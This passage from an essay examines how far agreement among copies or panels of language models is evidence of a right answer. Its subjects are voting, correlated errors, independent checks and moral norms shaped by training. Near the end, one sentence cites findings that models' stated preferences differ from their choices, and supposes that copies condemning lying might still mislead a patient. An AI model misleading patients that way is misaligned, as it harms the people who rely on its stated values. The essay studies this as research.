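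The smaller model showed the same pattern. In all ten comparisons, reasoning made wrong answers coincide more often and left fewer problems mostly wrong. On average, the share of problems that were mostly wrong fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. Some of the individual differences in the collision index are uncertain because a model that is usually right makes few errors to compare, so the evidence is mainly that all the differences are in the same direction.

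A model makes its errors on harder problems when it reasons, and this alone could have raised the collision index. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems on which both modes gave at least two wrong answers. The index was still higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough problems.

The two effects have opposite consequences for someone who relies on agreement. We can roughly estimate their sizes by averaging Althoubi's ten comparisons and treating the model as always wrong on the problems it usually gets wrong and always right on the others. The average collision index is then 0.37 without reasoning and 0.53 with it.

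| Out of 1,000 problems | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies agree on the right answer | 631 | 864 |
| Two copies agree on a wrong answer | 138 | 72 |
| Two copies disagree | 231 | 64 |
| Chance that an answer is right if two copies agree on it | 82% | 92% |

With reasoning on, an answer that two copies agree on is more likely to be right, because the model makes fewer mistakes. But agreement adds less. It raises the probability that the answer is right from 86% to 92%, compared with 63% to 82% without reasoning. When the model is wrong, its copies are also more likely to agree with reasoning on than off, so disagreement reveals a smaller share of its mistakes.

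Althoubi's own data support this, although the effect was modest. On the four benchmarks other than MATH-500, he scored how well agreement separated right answers from wrong ones, again on the scale from 0.5 to 1. With reasoning, the score fell from 0.87 to 0.81 for the smaller Qwen3 model and from 0.89 to 0.83 for the larger one.

### When a vote helps and when it hurts

A large vote can only improve accuracy on questions where the model's most common answer is right, and can only reduce it on the others. It can reduce accuracy on most questions and still raise the average. Bahuguna compared a vote of 64 samples with a single sample on GPQA Diamond. The vote was less accurate on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B, another small open model. Yet average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

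This happens because the losses are usually smaller than the gains. Suppose that on three questions out of four, the right answer has 20% of the probability and one wrong answer has 50%. A large vote lowers accuracy on those questions from 20% to zero. On the fourth question, the right answer has 40% and no other has more than 25%, so the vote raises accuracy from 40% to 100%. The 60 points gained on that question cancel the 20 lost on each of the other three. With four options, the right answer can win with little more than a quarter of the samples or lose with almost half, so voting can raise accuracy on a single question by nearly 75 points but can't lower it by more than 50. In Bahuguna's data, the largest gain was 70 points and the largest loss was 47.

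Agreement did little to distinguish the two kinds of question. When at least three quarters of Qwen's samples agreed, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time, compared with about 30% when fewer agreed. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, no better than at lower levels of agreement. Llama's accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from random guessing, so there were few right answers for agreement to identify. Both models are small, and neither was trained to reason at length.

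Giving more weight to confident samples doesn't help either. Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting votes by signs of confidence, with eight models and five sets of problems, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain majority vote. The weighted and plain votes picked the same answer 98.5% of the time. Bahuguna's comparison of right and wrong samples for the same question suggests a reason, since confidence in the final answer letter was not detectably higher in the right ones.

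Voting works much better when models are already fairly accurate or when their wrong answers differ from one another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports an early result in which a vote of 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. Dufour and colleagues found some improvement from voting on all seven of their tasks, including a rise from 38.0% to 49.8% on mathematical olympiad problems.

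Repeated sampling can help newer models too. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) used GPT-5.4 as a judge to score four responses to the same request from 1 to 10. It gave the best response the highest score on 71.7% of requests with one round of scoring, and on 81.5% with the average of eight rounds. Smaller models gained more, and most of the improvement came from the first three rounds.

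Some of that gain came from breaking ties for the highest score, which Lail and Markham counted as failures. Ties fell from 20.4% of requests to 4.5%. The figures imply that the judge also chose a worse response outright more often, on about 14% of requests instead of 8%. Averaging removed much of the randomness in the scores, which made both the judge's correct and mistaken preferences clearer.

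Agreement can also be used to decide when to stop sampling. Ding used answers already collected to simulate a system that stopped once the samples reached a consensus. It took about 20 samples per question on average instead of 50, and its majority answers were wrong just as often.

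## What makes agreement count for more?

If a model's most common answer is wrong, more samples won't correct it, so the pharmacist needs sources that might not make the same mistake. She could try asking several different models, giving the copies different prompts or documents, or checking the answer without relying on any model.

### Asking different models

Two models from different companies have different weights, so one may not have a mistake that the other picked up by chance in training. But their developers train them with similar methods and on much of the same public text, so both could pick up a misconception common in that text.

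Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this overlap with nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one most of 100 human readers had chosen. The correlation between any two models' errors averaged 0.39, so the nine models counted as only 2.18 independent votes, and adding more similar models could not raise that number above about 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model on 71.8%.

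Differences of convention may explain a few of the shared errors, since human readers disagree about some of these sentences, but they can't be the main explanation. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the readers agreed, the nine models still counted as only 2.67 votes. Choosing models from different developers didn't help much either. The average correlation was 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different ones. The two most similar models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers and had a correlation of 0.60.

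Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer. They paired models from two public leaderboards and counted only the multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, a pair chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on the other leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

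More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even when different companies had built them. This is a reason to doubt that better models will make better panels. Part of the explanation may be that the questions strong models still get wrong often have an especially tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key.

The trading models that Zhang counted as 1.03 effective votes are an extreme case. Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek each gave daily advice to buy or sell large US stocks, and the advice was right if the stock moved in the predicted direction over about a month. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.96. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, but would have been right 64.9% of the time if their errors had been independent.

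The models nearly always advised buying, so all three were usually right when a stock rose and wrong when it fell. That habit could produce this correlation even if they shared no detailed misconception about a company. Judging from Zhang's figures for 161 sets of calls, they unanimously advised buying on 100 of the 103 occasions when the stock rose and on 55 of the 58 when it didn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.02. Unanimous advice to buy was therefore almost no evidence that a stock would rise.

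Liu (2026) got a far better result in *LLMs as a Jury*. Four models from different developers answered each problem once, without seeing the others' work. On MATH-500, all four gave the same answer to 85% of the problems, and 99.5% of those answers were right (all but about two of 425).

Four different models could also do better than many samples of one. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition, a vote among the four got 70% right, while a vote among 32 samples from one of them got 43%. When Liu compared panels of different models with repeated samples from equally accurate models, the panels still led by 12 to 17 points on these problems.

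### Why panels differ so much

The 99.5% figure is partly due to easy questions. The panel's majority was right on 95.6% of MATH-500 problems overall, so the odds that its answer was right were already about 22 to 1 without knowing how many models agreed. The table compares those odds with the odds after a unanimous vote, calculated from the published figures.

| Panel and questions | Majority right, all questions | Share unanimous | Right when unanimous | Odds multiplied by about |
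|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, MATH-500 | 95.6% | 85% | 99.5% | 9 |
| Liu, GPQA Diamond | 36.9% | 13% | 76.9% | 6 |
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 72.0% | 32% | 90.9% | 4 |
| Liu, MMLU-Pro | 45.8% | 48% | 70.2% | 3 |

Liu's panel did surprisingly badly on the two multiple-choice sets. One of its members, Claude Sonnet 4.6, got 63% of a smaller set of GPQA questions right in Ding's tests, described earlier. Something in the setup may have lowered the models' scores, so the figures might not carry over to other panels. Even so, unanimity multiplied the odds by at least 3 in every row, compared with 1.2 to 1.9 for strong agreement among samples of one GPT-4.1 model on GPQA. The comparison is rough because the tasks and the levels of agreement differ, but it suggests that agreement among different models counts for more.

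The remaining differences depend largely on whether wrong answers coincide. Liu treats a unanimous error as two events. All the models must be wrong, and they must all land on the same wrong answer. If each wrong model independently gives the most tempting wrong answer with probability s, then for a panel of M models

P(all agree on that wrong answer) = P(all are wrong) × s^M.

Suppose four models are all wrong on the same 5% of questions, and on those questions each independently has probability s of giving a particular wrong answer. If s is 0.3, as it might be when there are many ways to go wrong, all four give that answer on only 0.04% of all questions. If s is 0.8, they do so on about 2%. Mathematics problems with open answers tend to be like the first case. Multiple-choice questions are more like the second, partly because question writers often make the wrong answers tempting.

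Liu looked at the GPQA questions on which all four models gave the same wrong answer and found shared habits behind the errors, such as reporting a quantity in the unit textbooks normally use. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* includes a question that GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all answered with D, although the listed answer is B. Either the four models share a misconception or the answer key is wrong, and we can't tell which from their agreement.

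This also explains how Liu's panel could do so well even though its errors were quite strongly correlated. The correlation between models from different developers was 0.47, higher than in Kohli's panel, so the four models counted as only about 1.7 effective votes. But that correlation measures whether two models are wrong on the same questions, not whether they give the same wrong answer, which is what matters to someone who relies on agreement.

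Pairwise correlations still help predict how a typical committee will do. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) estimated these correlations from half the cases in four yes-or-no benchmarks and predicted how serious committees' mistakes would be on the other half. The fit between prediction and result, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.84 when they assumed independence to 0.97 when they included the correlations.

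Pairwise correlations are less reliable for predicting how often every model will fail on the same problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 MATH-500 problems, or 5.2%, whereas a standard statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. A vote can only return an answer that some member gave, so no vote among these models could have been right on more than 94.8% of the problems. Liu found far fewer unanimous errors, but the two results are compatible because models that are all wrong may still give different answers.

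### Accuracy or variety?

A more varied panel isn't always a better one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the effects of accuracy and correlation for two models that judge whether claims are true. If each model accepts a false claim with probability p, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

P(both accept a false claim) = p² + ρ × p(1 − p).

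If each model accepts 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both models accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 and halving each model's error rate reduces it to 4.2%. Gorbett and colleagues ran tests that read the models' verdicts from their internal activations, and found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a different way of reading the activations, that share rose slightly.

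When models differ in ability, weak ones can also outvote strong ones. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. The majority was right on 84.3% of them, compared with 75% for the average model and 90.5% for the best. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A hospital that knew which model was best on its own questions might do better to ask that model alone. If it doesn't know, a vote gives it some protection against picking a poor model.

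The pattern is similar for numerical estimates, where errors can cancel out rather than only be outvoted. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open models for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. Errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. Averaging thirty copies typically gave an error 1.7% lower than that of one copy. A mixture of five similarly accurate models had an error 6.6% lower than that of teams of copies of each one. But none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. All the models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, and averaging can't remove an error that every model makes in the same direction.

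Weighting the models by their past answers can work better than counting them equally. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) combined probability estimates from 15 models for events such as political decisions. He learned the weights from 160 older questions and tested them on 94 newer ones, where the combination was more accurate than any single model. The models were still considerably less accurate than a prediction market, whose prices reflect what many human traders know.

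### Giving copies different prompts

Varying the prompt across copies can remove mistakes that the prompt causes. If copies tend to avoid option D, for instance, giving them the options in different orders stops that habit from pushing all of them towards the same answer. The pharmacist could ask half of her copies whether the drugs are safe together and the other half whether combining them is dangerous. If the model's output is "yes" whatever the question, the two halves would then give contradictory answers.

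Gorbett and colleagues use such contradictions to find shared errors without knowing the right answers. They present a claim and its opposite separately, for example "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they must share at least one error. But the method misses the error when a model consistently accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. The copies could likewise share a mistake about the drugs and still answer both of the pharmacist's questions consistently.

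A more ambitious idea is to make copies reason in different ways, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, tried this at AIMO 3, an AI competition with 50 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The system made eight attempts at each problem with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and chose an answer by a vote weighted by confidence. With the same prompt for all eight attempts, it solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs.

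Nitarach then prompted the model to start with small cases in some attempts, to work backwards from the constraints in others, and to classify the problem and apply a standard technique in others. Three mixtures of these strategies with the original prompt solved 40, 40 and 38 problems. The original prompt alone had solved anywhere from 34 to 42, so the experiment shows no clear gain or loss.

One likely reason is that the new strategies were no better than the original and perhaps slightly worse. When all eight attempts used the same new strategy, they solved 37, 39 or 36 problems, depending on the strategy. Mixing the strategies in may have made mistakes coincide less, but it also replaced some good attempts with weaker ones. Also, at a temperature of 1, attempts with the same prompt already solve a problem in different ways. Using a smaller version of the model made far more difference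 than any prompt, reducing the average score to 31.

Nitarach also reports that the correlation between attempts was already slightly negative, which would leave nothing for new prompts to improve. This part of the explanation fails because the formula estimates the correlation separately for each problem, using that problem's own success rate. Whenever some of N attempts at a problem succeed and others fail, the formula gives −1/(N − 1), whatever the model does. For eight attempts, that is −0.14. The correlation that limits a vote comes from differences between problems, which this calculation can't measure. If the model lacks an idea that a problem requires, all four strategies could easily fail together.

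The same trade-off appeared in *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026), which gave copies different personas and asked them to judge which stories were alike. The more distinctive of the two sets of personas had less correlated errors (0.39 versus 0.46), but its members were less accurate individually. The two sets' votes were about equally accurate, at 75.3% and 76.0%.

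Different prompts helped more in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026). The model judged proofs more accurately with twelve prompts that each checked a different aspect of the proof than with the best single prompt repeated twelve times. Combining all twelve sets of instructions in one prompt worked no better than an ordinary prompt. The gain was probably larger than in AIMO 3 because these copies had different questions to answer. A copy that checks the algebra and a copy that looks for missing cases may each find an error that the other wasn't looking for. If all the copies accept a proof, it has passed twelve different checks, although a misconception in the weights could still affect several of them.

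### Ten copies and ten documents

A new document can give a copy information about the drugs that isn't in the weights, which a new prompt usually can't. If ten copies each read a different study, their agreement counts for more because they are drawing on partly separate evidence.

Suppose each document about the two drugs is right 90% of the time, whether the drugs are safe or dangerous, and each copy repeats its document's conclusion. If ten copies read the same document and all answer yes, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9, the same as for one copy. If each copy instead reads a different document, the documents' errors are independent, and all ten copies answer yes, the ratio is 9^10, or about 3.5 billion.

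That second figure assumes that the copies never misunderstand what they read in the same way. Suppose instead there is a 1% chance that the model misreads every document about these drugs as a yes, perhaps because it confuses one of them with a safer drug that has a similar name. For ten independent documents, the likelihood ratio is then

(0.99 × 0.9^10 + 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.1^10 + 0.01) = 35.5.

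| What the ten copies read | Likelihood ratio for ten yeses, no misreading | With a 1% chance of a shared misreading |
|---|---|---|
| One document | 9 | 8.3 |
| Ten documents that repeat one study | 9 | 8.3 |
| Ten independent documents | 3.5 billion | 35.5 |

Reading ten independent documents is still better than reading one. From even odds, ten yeses raise the probability that the drugs are safe to 97%, compared with 89% for one yes. But the shared interpreter removes nearly all of the advantage the ten documents seemed to offer. As in the line-up example, some dissent would be reassuring. Eight yeses and two noes have a likelihood ratio of 9^6, or about 530,000, because the noes rule out this misreading.

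Many web searches could fall in the middle row of the table. Ten pages may all repeat one press release, and a copy that reads only one of them can't tell. Because the copies have the same weights, they are also likely to type similar search terms and trust similar websites. If they all search for reasons the drugs are safe, they may never find the report of a bad reaction. The pharmacist could reduce this risk by assigning the sources herself, for example by giving each copy the records of a different hospital.

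The extra evidence comes from the documents, so one copy that carefully read all ten could provide nearly as much. But dividing the documents among ten copies guards against random misreadings and prevents the first document from influencing how a copy reads the second. Similarly, if ten copies each measured a different sample of the combined drugs, each measurement would be new evidence, provided the instruments didn't share a fault.

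Access to documents doesn't guarantee that a model uses them well. Manrique and colleagues recommend basing legal answers on authoritative sources, but they cite an earlier study in which commercial legal research tools retrieved documents and still answered 17% to 33% of questions incorrectly.

### Checking the answer by other means

The likelihood ratio in the two-level model could never exceed 4, but a test that doesn't rely on the language model has no such limit. Suppose a laboratory test detects 99% of dangerous combinations, gives a false alarm for 5% of safe ones, and makes errors that are independent of the language model's. Starting from even odds, the pharmacist's thousand yeses put the odds at 4 to 1 that the drugs are safe. An alarm from the test multiplies those odds by 0.05/0.99, which leaves a 17% chance that the drugs are safe. Another million yeses from the language model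 wouldn't change that. If the test gives no alarm, the odds of safety rise to 380 to 1.

In mathematics, a check can be even more decisive. If 999 copies agree that 8,051 is prime and one copy answers that it equals 83 × 97, anyone can multiply the two numbers and see that the lone copy is right, without knowing how reliable that copy is.

A proof assistant extends this to long arguments. It is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. Once it has accepted a proof, agreement from more copies adds practically nothing, and copies that doubt the proof are almost certainly wrong. A person who knows the subject should still read the formal statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof, to check that it means the same as the original question. A model that misunderstood the question could translate it into the wrong statement and then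 prove that statement correctly, and ten copies might well make the same mistranslation.

Checks can also recover right answers that a vote discards. In an analysis of AIMO 3 by the competition's organisers, at least one of 20 attempts by gpt-oss-120b was right on about 45.5 of the 50 problems, roughly six more than a vote among eight attempts got right on average. A program that tests whether an answer satisfies the problem's conditions might identify some of the right answers that the vote missed. In the study of Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a legal answer is much harder to test with a program.

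Asking a model to pick out the right answer is a poor substitute for such a check. Liu had one model generate twelve solutions to each problem and then score them. On AIME 2024, the highest-scoring solution was right 30% of the time, compared with 37% for a plain vote among the same twelve. Chen tried to predict from each question which of 15 models would answer it correctly. Several trained programs and a language model given a description of each model's strengths achieved almost none of the possible improvement. The language model always chose the model with the best overall record.

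For computer code, checking for agreement can involve an experiment. Liu ran programs written by different models on the same inputs and counted two programs as agreeing if they produced the same outputs. When all the programs agreed, 95.2% of them passed a separate set of tests, compared with 52.9% when they didn't. This check is useful when there are no tests yet, but nearly one in twenty of the unanimous programs still failed the separate tests.

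The tests also have to be able to catch the mistake. If a copy writes both a program and its tests, it may build the same misunderstanding of the task into both. A hospital checking dose-calculating software would do better to use doses a pharmacist worked out independently, including some for unusual patients. If the software got one of those doses wrong, the hospital would have good reason not to use it, even if a thousand copies had approved it.

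## What does agreement on a norm show?

A laboratory test can show that a thousand copies are wrong about two drugs, but it is much harder to think of a test that could show they are wrong about how to treat people. Suppose the pharmacist asks the copies whether it is wrong to lie to a patient about a dispensing error that did no harm, and all thousand answer yes. Their agreement might be evidence about morality, or only about the model. For some other norms, such as which name a hospital should use for a drug, agreement helps create the norm.

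### Conventions

"Paracetamol" and "acetaminophen" are two names for the same painkiller. Neither is more accurate, but records are easier to read if everyone in a hospital uses the same one. If 900 of the 1,000 agents that write a hospital's records already use "paracetamol", a new agent has a good reason to use it too, and the reason gets stronger as more agents adopt it. Their agreement therefore counts for far more than one agent's choice, even if they all run on the same model.

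The jury theorem does not apply to this choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theorem needs a correct answer that does not depend on who is in the group, how they deliberate or how their votes are combined. A convention has no such answer, because if the agents had settled on "acetaminophen", that would have been the right name to use.

Some questions about a convention have answers that don't depend on what the copies agree on, such as whether "paracetamol" or "acetaminophen" leads to fewer mix-ups. Agreement on such a question is ordinary evidence, limited by the copies' shared weights. If a thousand copies separately answer that they would choose "paracetamol", they share a preference, but a convention also requires them to use the name with one another.

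### Can a moral claim be correct?

Most people don't think lying to patients would become acceptable if enough copies voted for it. If they are right, "lying to this patient is wrong" is not a convention among the copies, and the jury theorem might apply to it. The theorem applies only if such a claim can be correct, which philosophers dispute.

Moral realists think the copies' votes on a norm can match the truth or miss it. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, defines realism about value as the view that some truths about what is good or right hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, including those we would have after reflection. Some realists identify these truths with natural facts, much as water is H₂O, and others think they are not reducible to anything else.

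Constructivists think that moral truths depend on attitudes, but not simply on what someone believes now. On one view Street describes, a person has a reason to do something if she would judge that she does after adjusting her judgements until they fit together (reflective equilibrium). She can therefore be wrong about her reasons today. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, such facts are enough for a jury theorem, provided that society constructed them before the vote.

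Others doubt that moral judgements can be correct or incorrect. A moral judgement might instead express a desire or an attitude, as "liquorice is disgusting" perhaps does. If so, a thousand matching answers would show only that the copies respond alike, and the jury theorem would not apply.

This disagreement is far from resolved. In *Good as Usual* (2025), Timothy Williamson argues that there are mind-independent moral truths and that we know many of them. Clarke-Doane replies in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026) that even if Williamson is right, knowing what we ought to do does not settle what to do.

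The pharmacist may not have to wait for an answer, because her question could mean two things. If she is asking what her profession's code of conduct requires, she can look it up. The remaining difficulty is with the moral question of whether lying would be wrong even if the code allowed it.

### Values that come from training

Even if the moral question has a correct answer, copies trained to condemn lying would agree whether or not lying was wrong. Training can certainly move the values a model expresses. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) describes models trained on different mixtures of opinions, whose answers to questions about values shifted with the mixture. (The measurement was delicate, since reversing the order of the answer options usually reversed the direction of the shift.)

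If a developer had decided to train the model to condemn lying to patients whether or not it is wrong, and such training works 99% of the time, the probability of a yes would be 99% either way, and the likelihood ratio would be 1. The copies would be like Goldman's blind followers, and agreement among a thousand of them would give the pharmacist no reason to change her confidence that such lying is wrong.

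The real ratio is probably not exactly 1, because training may leave some moral questions open. Suppose there is a 90% chance that training fixed yes as the answer in advance and a 10% chance that the model had to work it out, in which case its settled answer is right 80% of the time. The probability of a yes is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 98% if lying is wrong and 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 92% if it isn't. The ratio is about 1.07, which would move the pharmacist from 50% to 52%. A thousand copies that share the same settled answer give the same ratio as one copy.

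A no would be much more informative. On the same assumptions, its probability is 8% if lying is acceptable and 2% if lying is wrong, a ratio of 4 in favour of lying being acceptable. An answer that the training was designed to prevent is more likely to have some other source.

Many philosophers think that basic moral truths could not have been different, so it is odd to assign probabilities to "if lying isn't wrong". The pharmacist can still read the figures as describing her uncertainty across many moral questions.

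### Debunking arguments

Human moral beliefs have shared causes too. Street argues that natural selection has strongly influenced them. People in very different cultures judge that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they have reason to return a favour. The opposite judgements are conceivable, but creatures that acted on them would have left few descendants. Selection influenced our considered judgements indirectly, by shaping basic tendencies. Chimpanzees show such tendencies too when they help those who have helped them.

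She then presents realists with a dilemma. They can deny any relation between these evolutionary pressures and independent moral truths. In that case, our values might match those truths, but only by luck, as a boat left to the wind and tides might reach Bermuda.

Realists can instead claim that selection favoured ancestors who recognised moral truths. Street calls this the tracking account and thinks it is poor science. A simpler explanation is that judgements such as "I should protect my child" linked a situation to a useful response, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. These judgements would have been equally useful whether or not they were true.

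Reflection doesn't obviously help. Street accepts that people have revised their values a great deal by thinking about them, but they can only test some evaluative judgements against others. If all their evaluative judgements are contaminated, so are the ones they use to test the rest. The same would apply to a copy asked to reconsider its values, since it would rely on other values from the same training.

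Street thinks the realist picture of value is mistaken, but she does not conclude that all our values are. On her view, if evaluative truths depend on our attitudes, there is no mysterious coincidence to explain. A constructivist could still ask whether a model's training matched the attitudes of the people whose norms are in question.

Vavova (2014) argues in *Evolutionary Debunking of Moral Realism* that the evolutionary debunking argument gives us evidence of error only if evolution influenced our moral beliefs by selecting for fitness instead of truth, and the beliefs that improve fitness differ from the moral truths. She compares a successful debunker to an optometrist whose tests suggest that a patient is colour-blind. The optometrist has evidence that the patient's eyes are deceiving her, whereas a sceptic merely points out that they could be.

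A likelihood ratio of 1 means that the copies' agreement is no evidence either that lying is wrong or that it is acceptable. Someone who was already confident that lying is wrong should stay just as confident. To conclude that the copies are probably mistaken, she would need a reason to think that their training pushed them away from the truth.

### When the shared cause points the right way

One reply to Street is that a cause can produce true beliefs without tracking the truth. Skarsaune argues in *Darwin and Moral Realism* that evolution made us enjoy things that helped our ancestors reproduce, such as food and the welfare of their children, and that we came to value what we enjoy. If pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it, most of what we value in this way is good.

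Skarsaune credits a similar reply to David Enoch, who starts from the assumption that survival is good. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2010) calls Enoch's reply a "third factor" explanation, in which something else accounts for both the moral beliefs and the moral facts, and neither causes the other.

The obvious objection is that these replies assume a moral claim that evolution would have led us to believe anyway. Vavova objects to some other defences of realism on similar grounds. A colour-blind person can't reassure himself by insisting that he got the colour right this time, unless he has an independent check such as labelled colour cards.

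Skarsaune accepts the risk. If pleasure isn't usually good, he argues, many or most of our evaluative beliefs are probably false, and realists should be willing to say so. He also concedes that evolution may have misled us in other areas, but thinks its influence is weaker there. People do reject some of the tendencies it gave them, as Christian ethics rejects returning ill for ill.

The reply carries over to copies fairly well, and in one respect they are better placed than we are, because some of the people who wrote the training text and chose the model's values were presumably trying to find out what is right, which natural selection does not do. They may have noticed, for instance, that patients who discover a lie stop trusting their pharmacist. If that is part of what makes lying wrong, the same fact helps explain both why lying is wrong and why the model was trained not to lie. But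 developers may also choose values to avoid complaints or lawsuits. And if Street is right about human values, a model trained on them inherits the problem.

If training gives the model the right answer on 70% of disputed moral questions, whether that answer is yes or no, then a yes from one copy has a likelihood ratio of 70/30, or about 2.3, which is useful evidence. But the dispute over debunking is only about how strong the evidence from that first answer is, and neither side has given a reason to think that the other 999 copies' answers add much.

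Nobody knows whether 70% is too high or too low. A researcher can estimate how often a model is right about drug interactions by comparing its answers with known ones. To do the same for morality, she would need moral questions with known answers, and she could only decide what those answers are using her own moral judgement. That may be good enough for cruelty to animals, where hardly anyone disagrees, but not for the questions on which she most wants help.

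### What a thousand answers do establish

The engineer who maintains the system doesn't need to settle any of this, because she only wants to know what the model favours. As with the drug question, a thousand unanimous answers limit the model's rate of dissent on this prompt to about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The limit comes from the chance of seeing no dissent at all. If the model answers no with probability d, the chance of a thousand yeses in a row is (1 − d)^1000, which falls to 5% when

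d = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) = 0.3%.

A rate of dissent above about 0.3% would have produced at least one "no" more than 95% of the time. (A common shortcut for estimating this bound is to divide 3 by the number of samples.) If a million patients sent exactly this prompt, up to about 3,000 could still receive the opposite answer.

It also covers only the prompt she tested, at the same settings. Even if she picked her wording at random from all the ways hospital staff might put this question, she has tested only one wording, however often she repeats it. If the model answered no to 90% of those wordings, she would have had a one in ten chance of picking one that gets a yes. A yes to one wording lets her rule out, at 95% confidence, only that the model answers no to more than 95% of them.

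She would learn more by using the same thousand samples to ask a thousand randomly drawn wordings once each. If every answer were yes, that would bound the rate of dissent at 0.3% across all the ways staff ask the question. Even fifty random wordings would bound it at about 6%.

A stated value may not predict behaviour either. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites 2025 work by Gu and colleagues, who found that the preferences models state differ substantially from those their choices reveal. So even if a thousand copies of a model condemn lying, they might still mislead a patient when writing to her.

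### How stable are value judgements?

The largest differences in wording matter most. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) uses 2,939 personal conflicts posted to a Reddit forum where strangers judge who is at fault. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave verdicts on the original posts and on altered versions. The table gives the share of verdicts that changed.

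| What changed | GPT-4.1 | Average of four models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (three repeats did not all match) | 3.9% | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.3% | 7.5% |
| A persuasive remark, such as "everyone says I did the right thing" | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| The point of view of the story | 17.2% | 24.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict instead of after | 21.0% | 22.8% |
| Same instructions, moved to the system message | 39.0% | 22.5% |

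GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the four models when given the same prompt repeatedly. But moving the instructions from the user's message to the system message, where developers normally put standing instructions, changed 39% of its verdicts. Repeating the original prompt alone would not have revealed this.

The last two rows probably overstate how fragile ordinary verdicts are. They come from 100 posts that van Nuenen and Sachdeva selected to have equal numbers of four verdicts. In the full set, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other person, and those were by far the most stable. Some of the changes also alter the question slightly. The rewritten stories omit the forum's vocabulary, and being "at fault" may not be quite the same as being an "asshole" in the forum's sense.

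Repeating a question gives some warning that a model's verdict is fragile. When a model's verdict on a post varied between repeats, rewording the post was about twice as likely to change the verdict as when it hardly varied. One post came from a man who had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the ending was changed from asking whether he had done anything wrong to saying he didn't think he had, three models blamed him.

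Newer models have done well on simple paraphrases. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each gave the same verdict on both versions of a scenario in at least nine of ten paraphrased pairs. Ten pairs is a very small sample, and even a perfect score is compatible with a model that changes its verdict on 26% of paraphrases. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used 262 paraphrased prompts about choices such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. It found no reliable change in how often four models put the living creature first, but this is an average, so changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

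The order of the options can affect a model's answers more than their wording does. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models at six levels of severity. In 26 of the 30 combinations, reversing the order of the options changed how the model ranked moral principles or whether its choices formed a consistent ranking. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, with no change at three of the six levels.

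A model's answers can also depend on the task it is doing when the question comes up. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected over 1.2 million choices between two options from five models. The models chose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. The task changed how Llama-3.3-70B ranked countries on qualities such as culture in 37% of comparisons. Paraphrasing did so in 10%, and changing the temperature did so in 5%, about what chance alone would produce.

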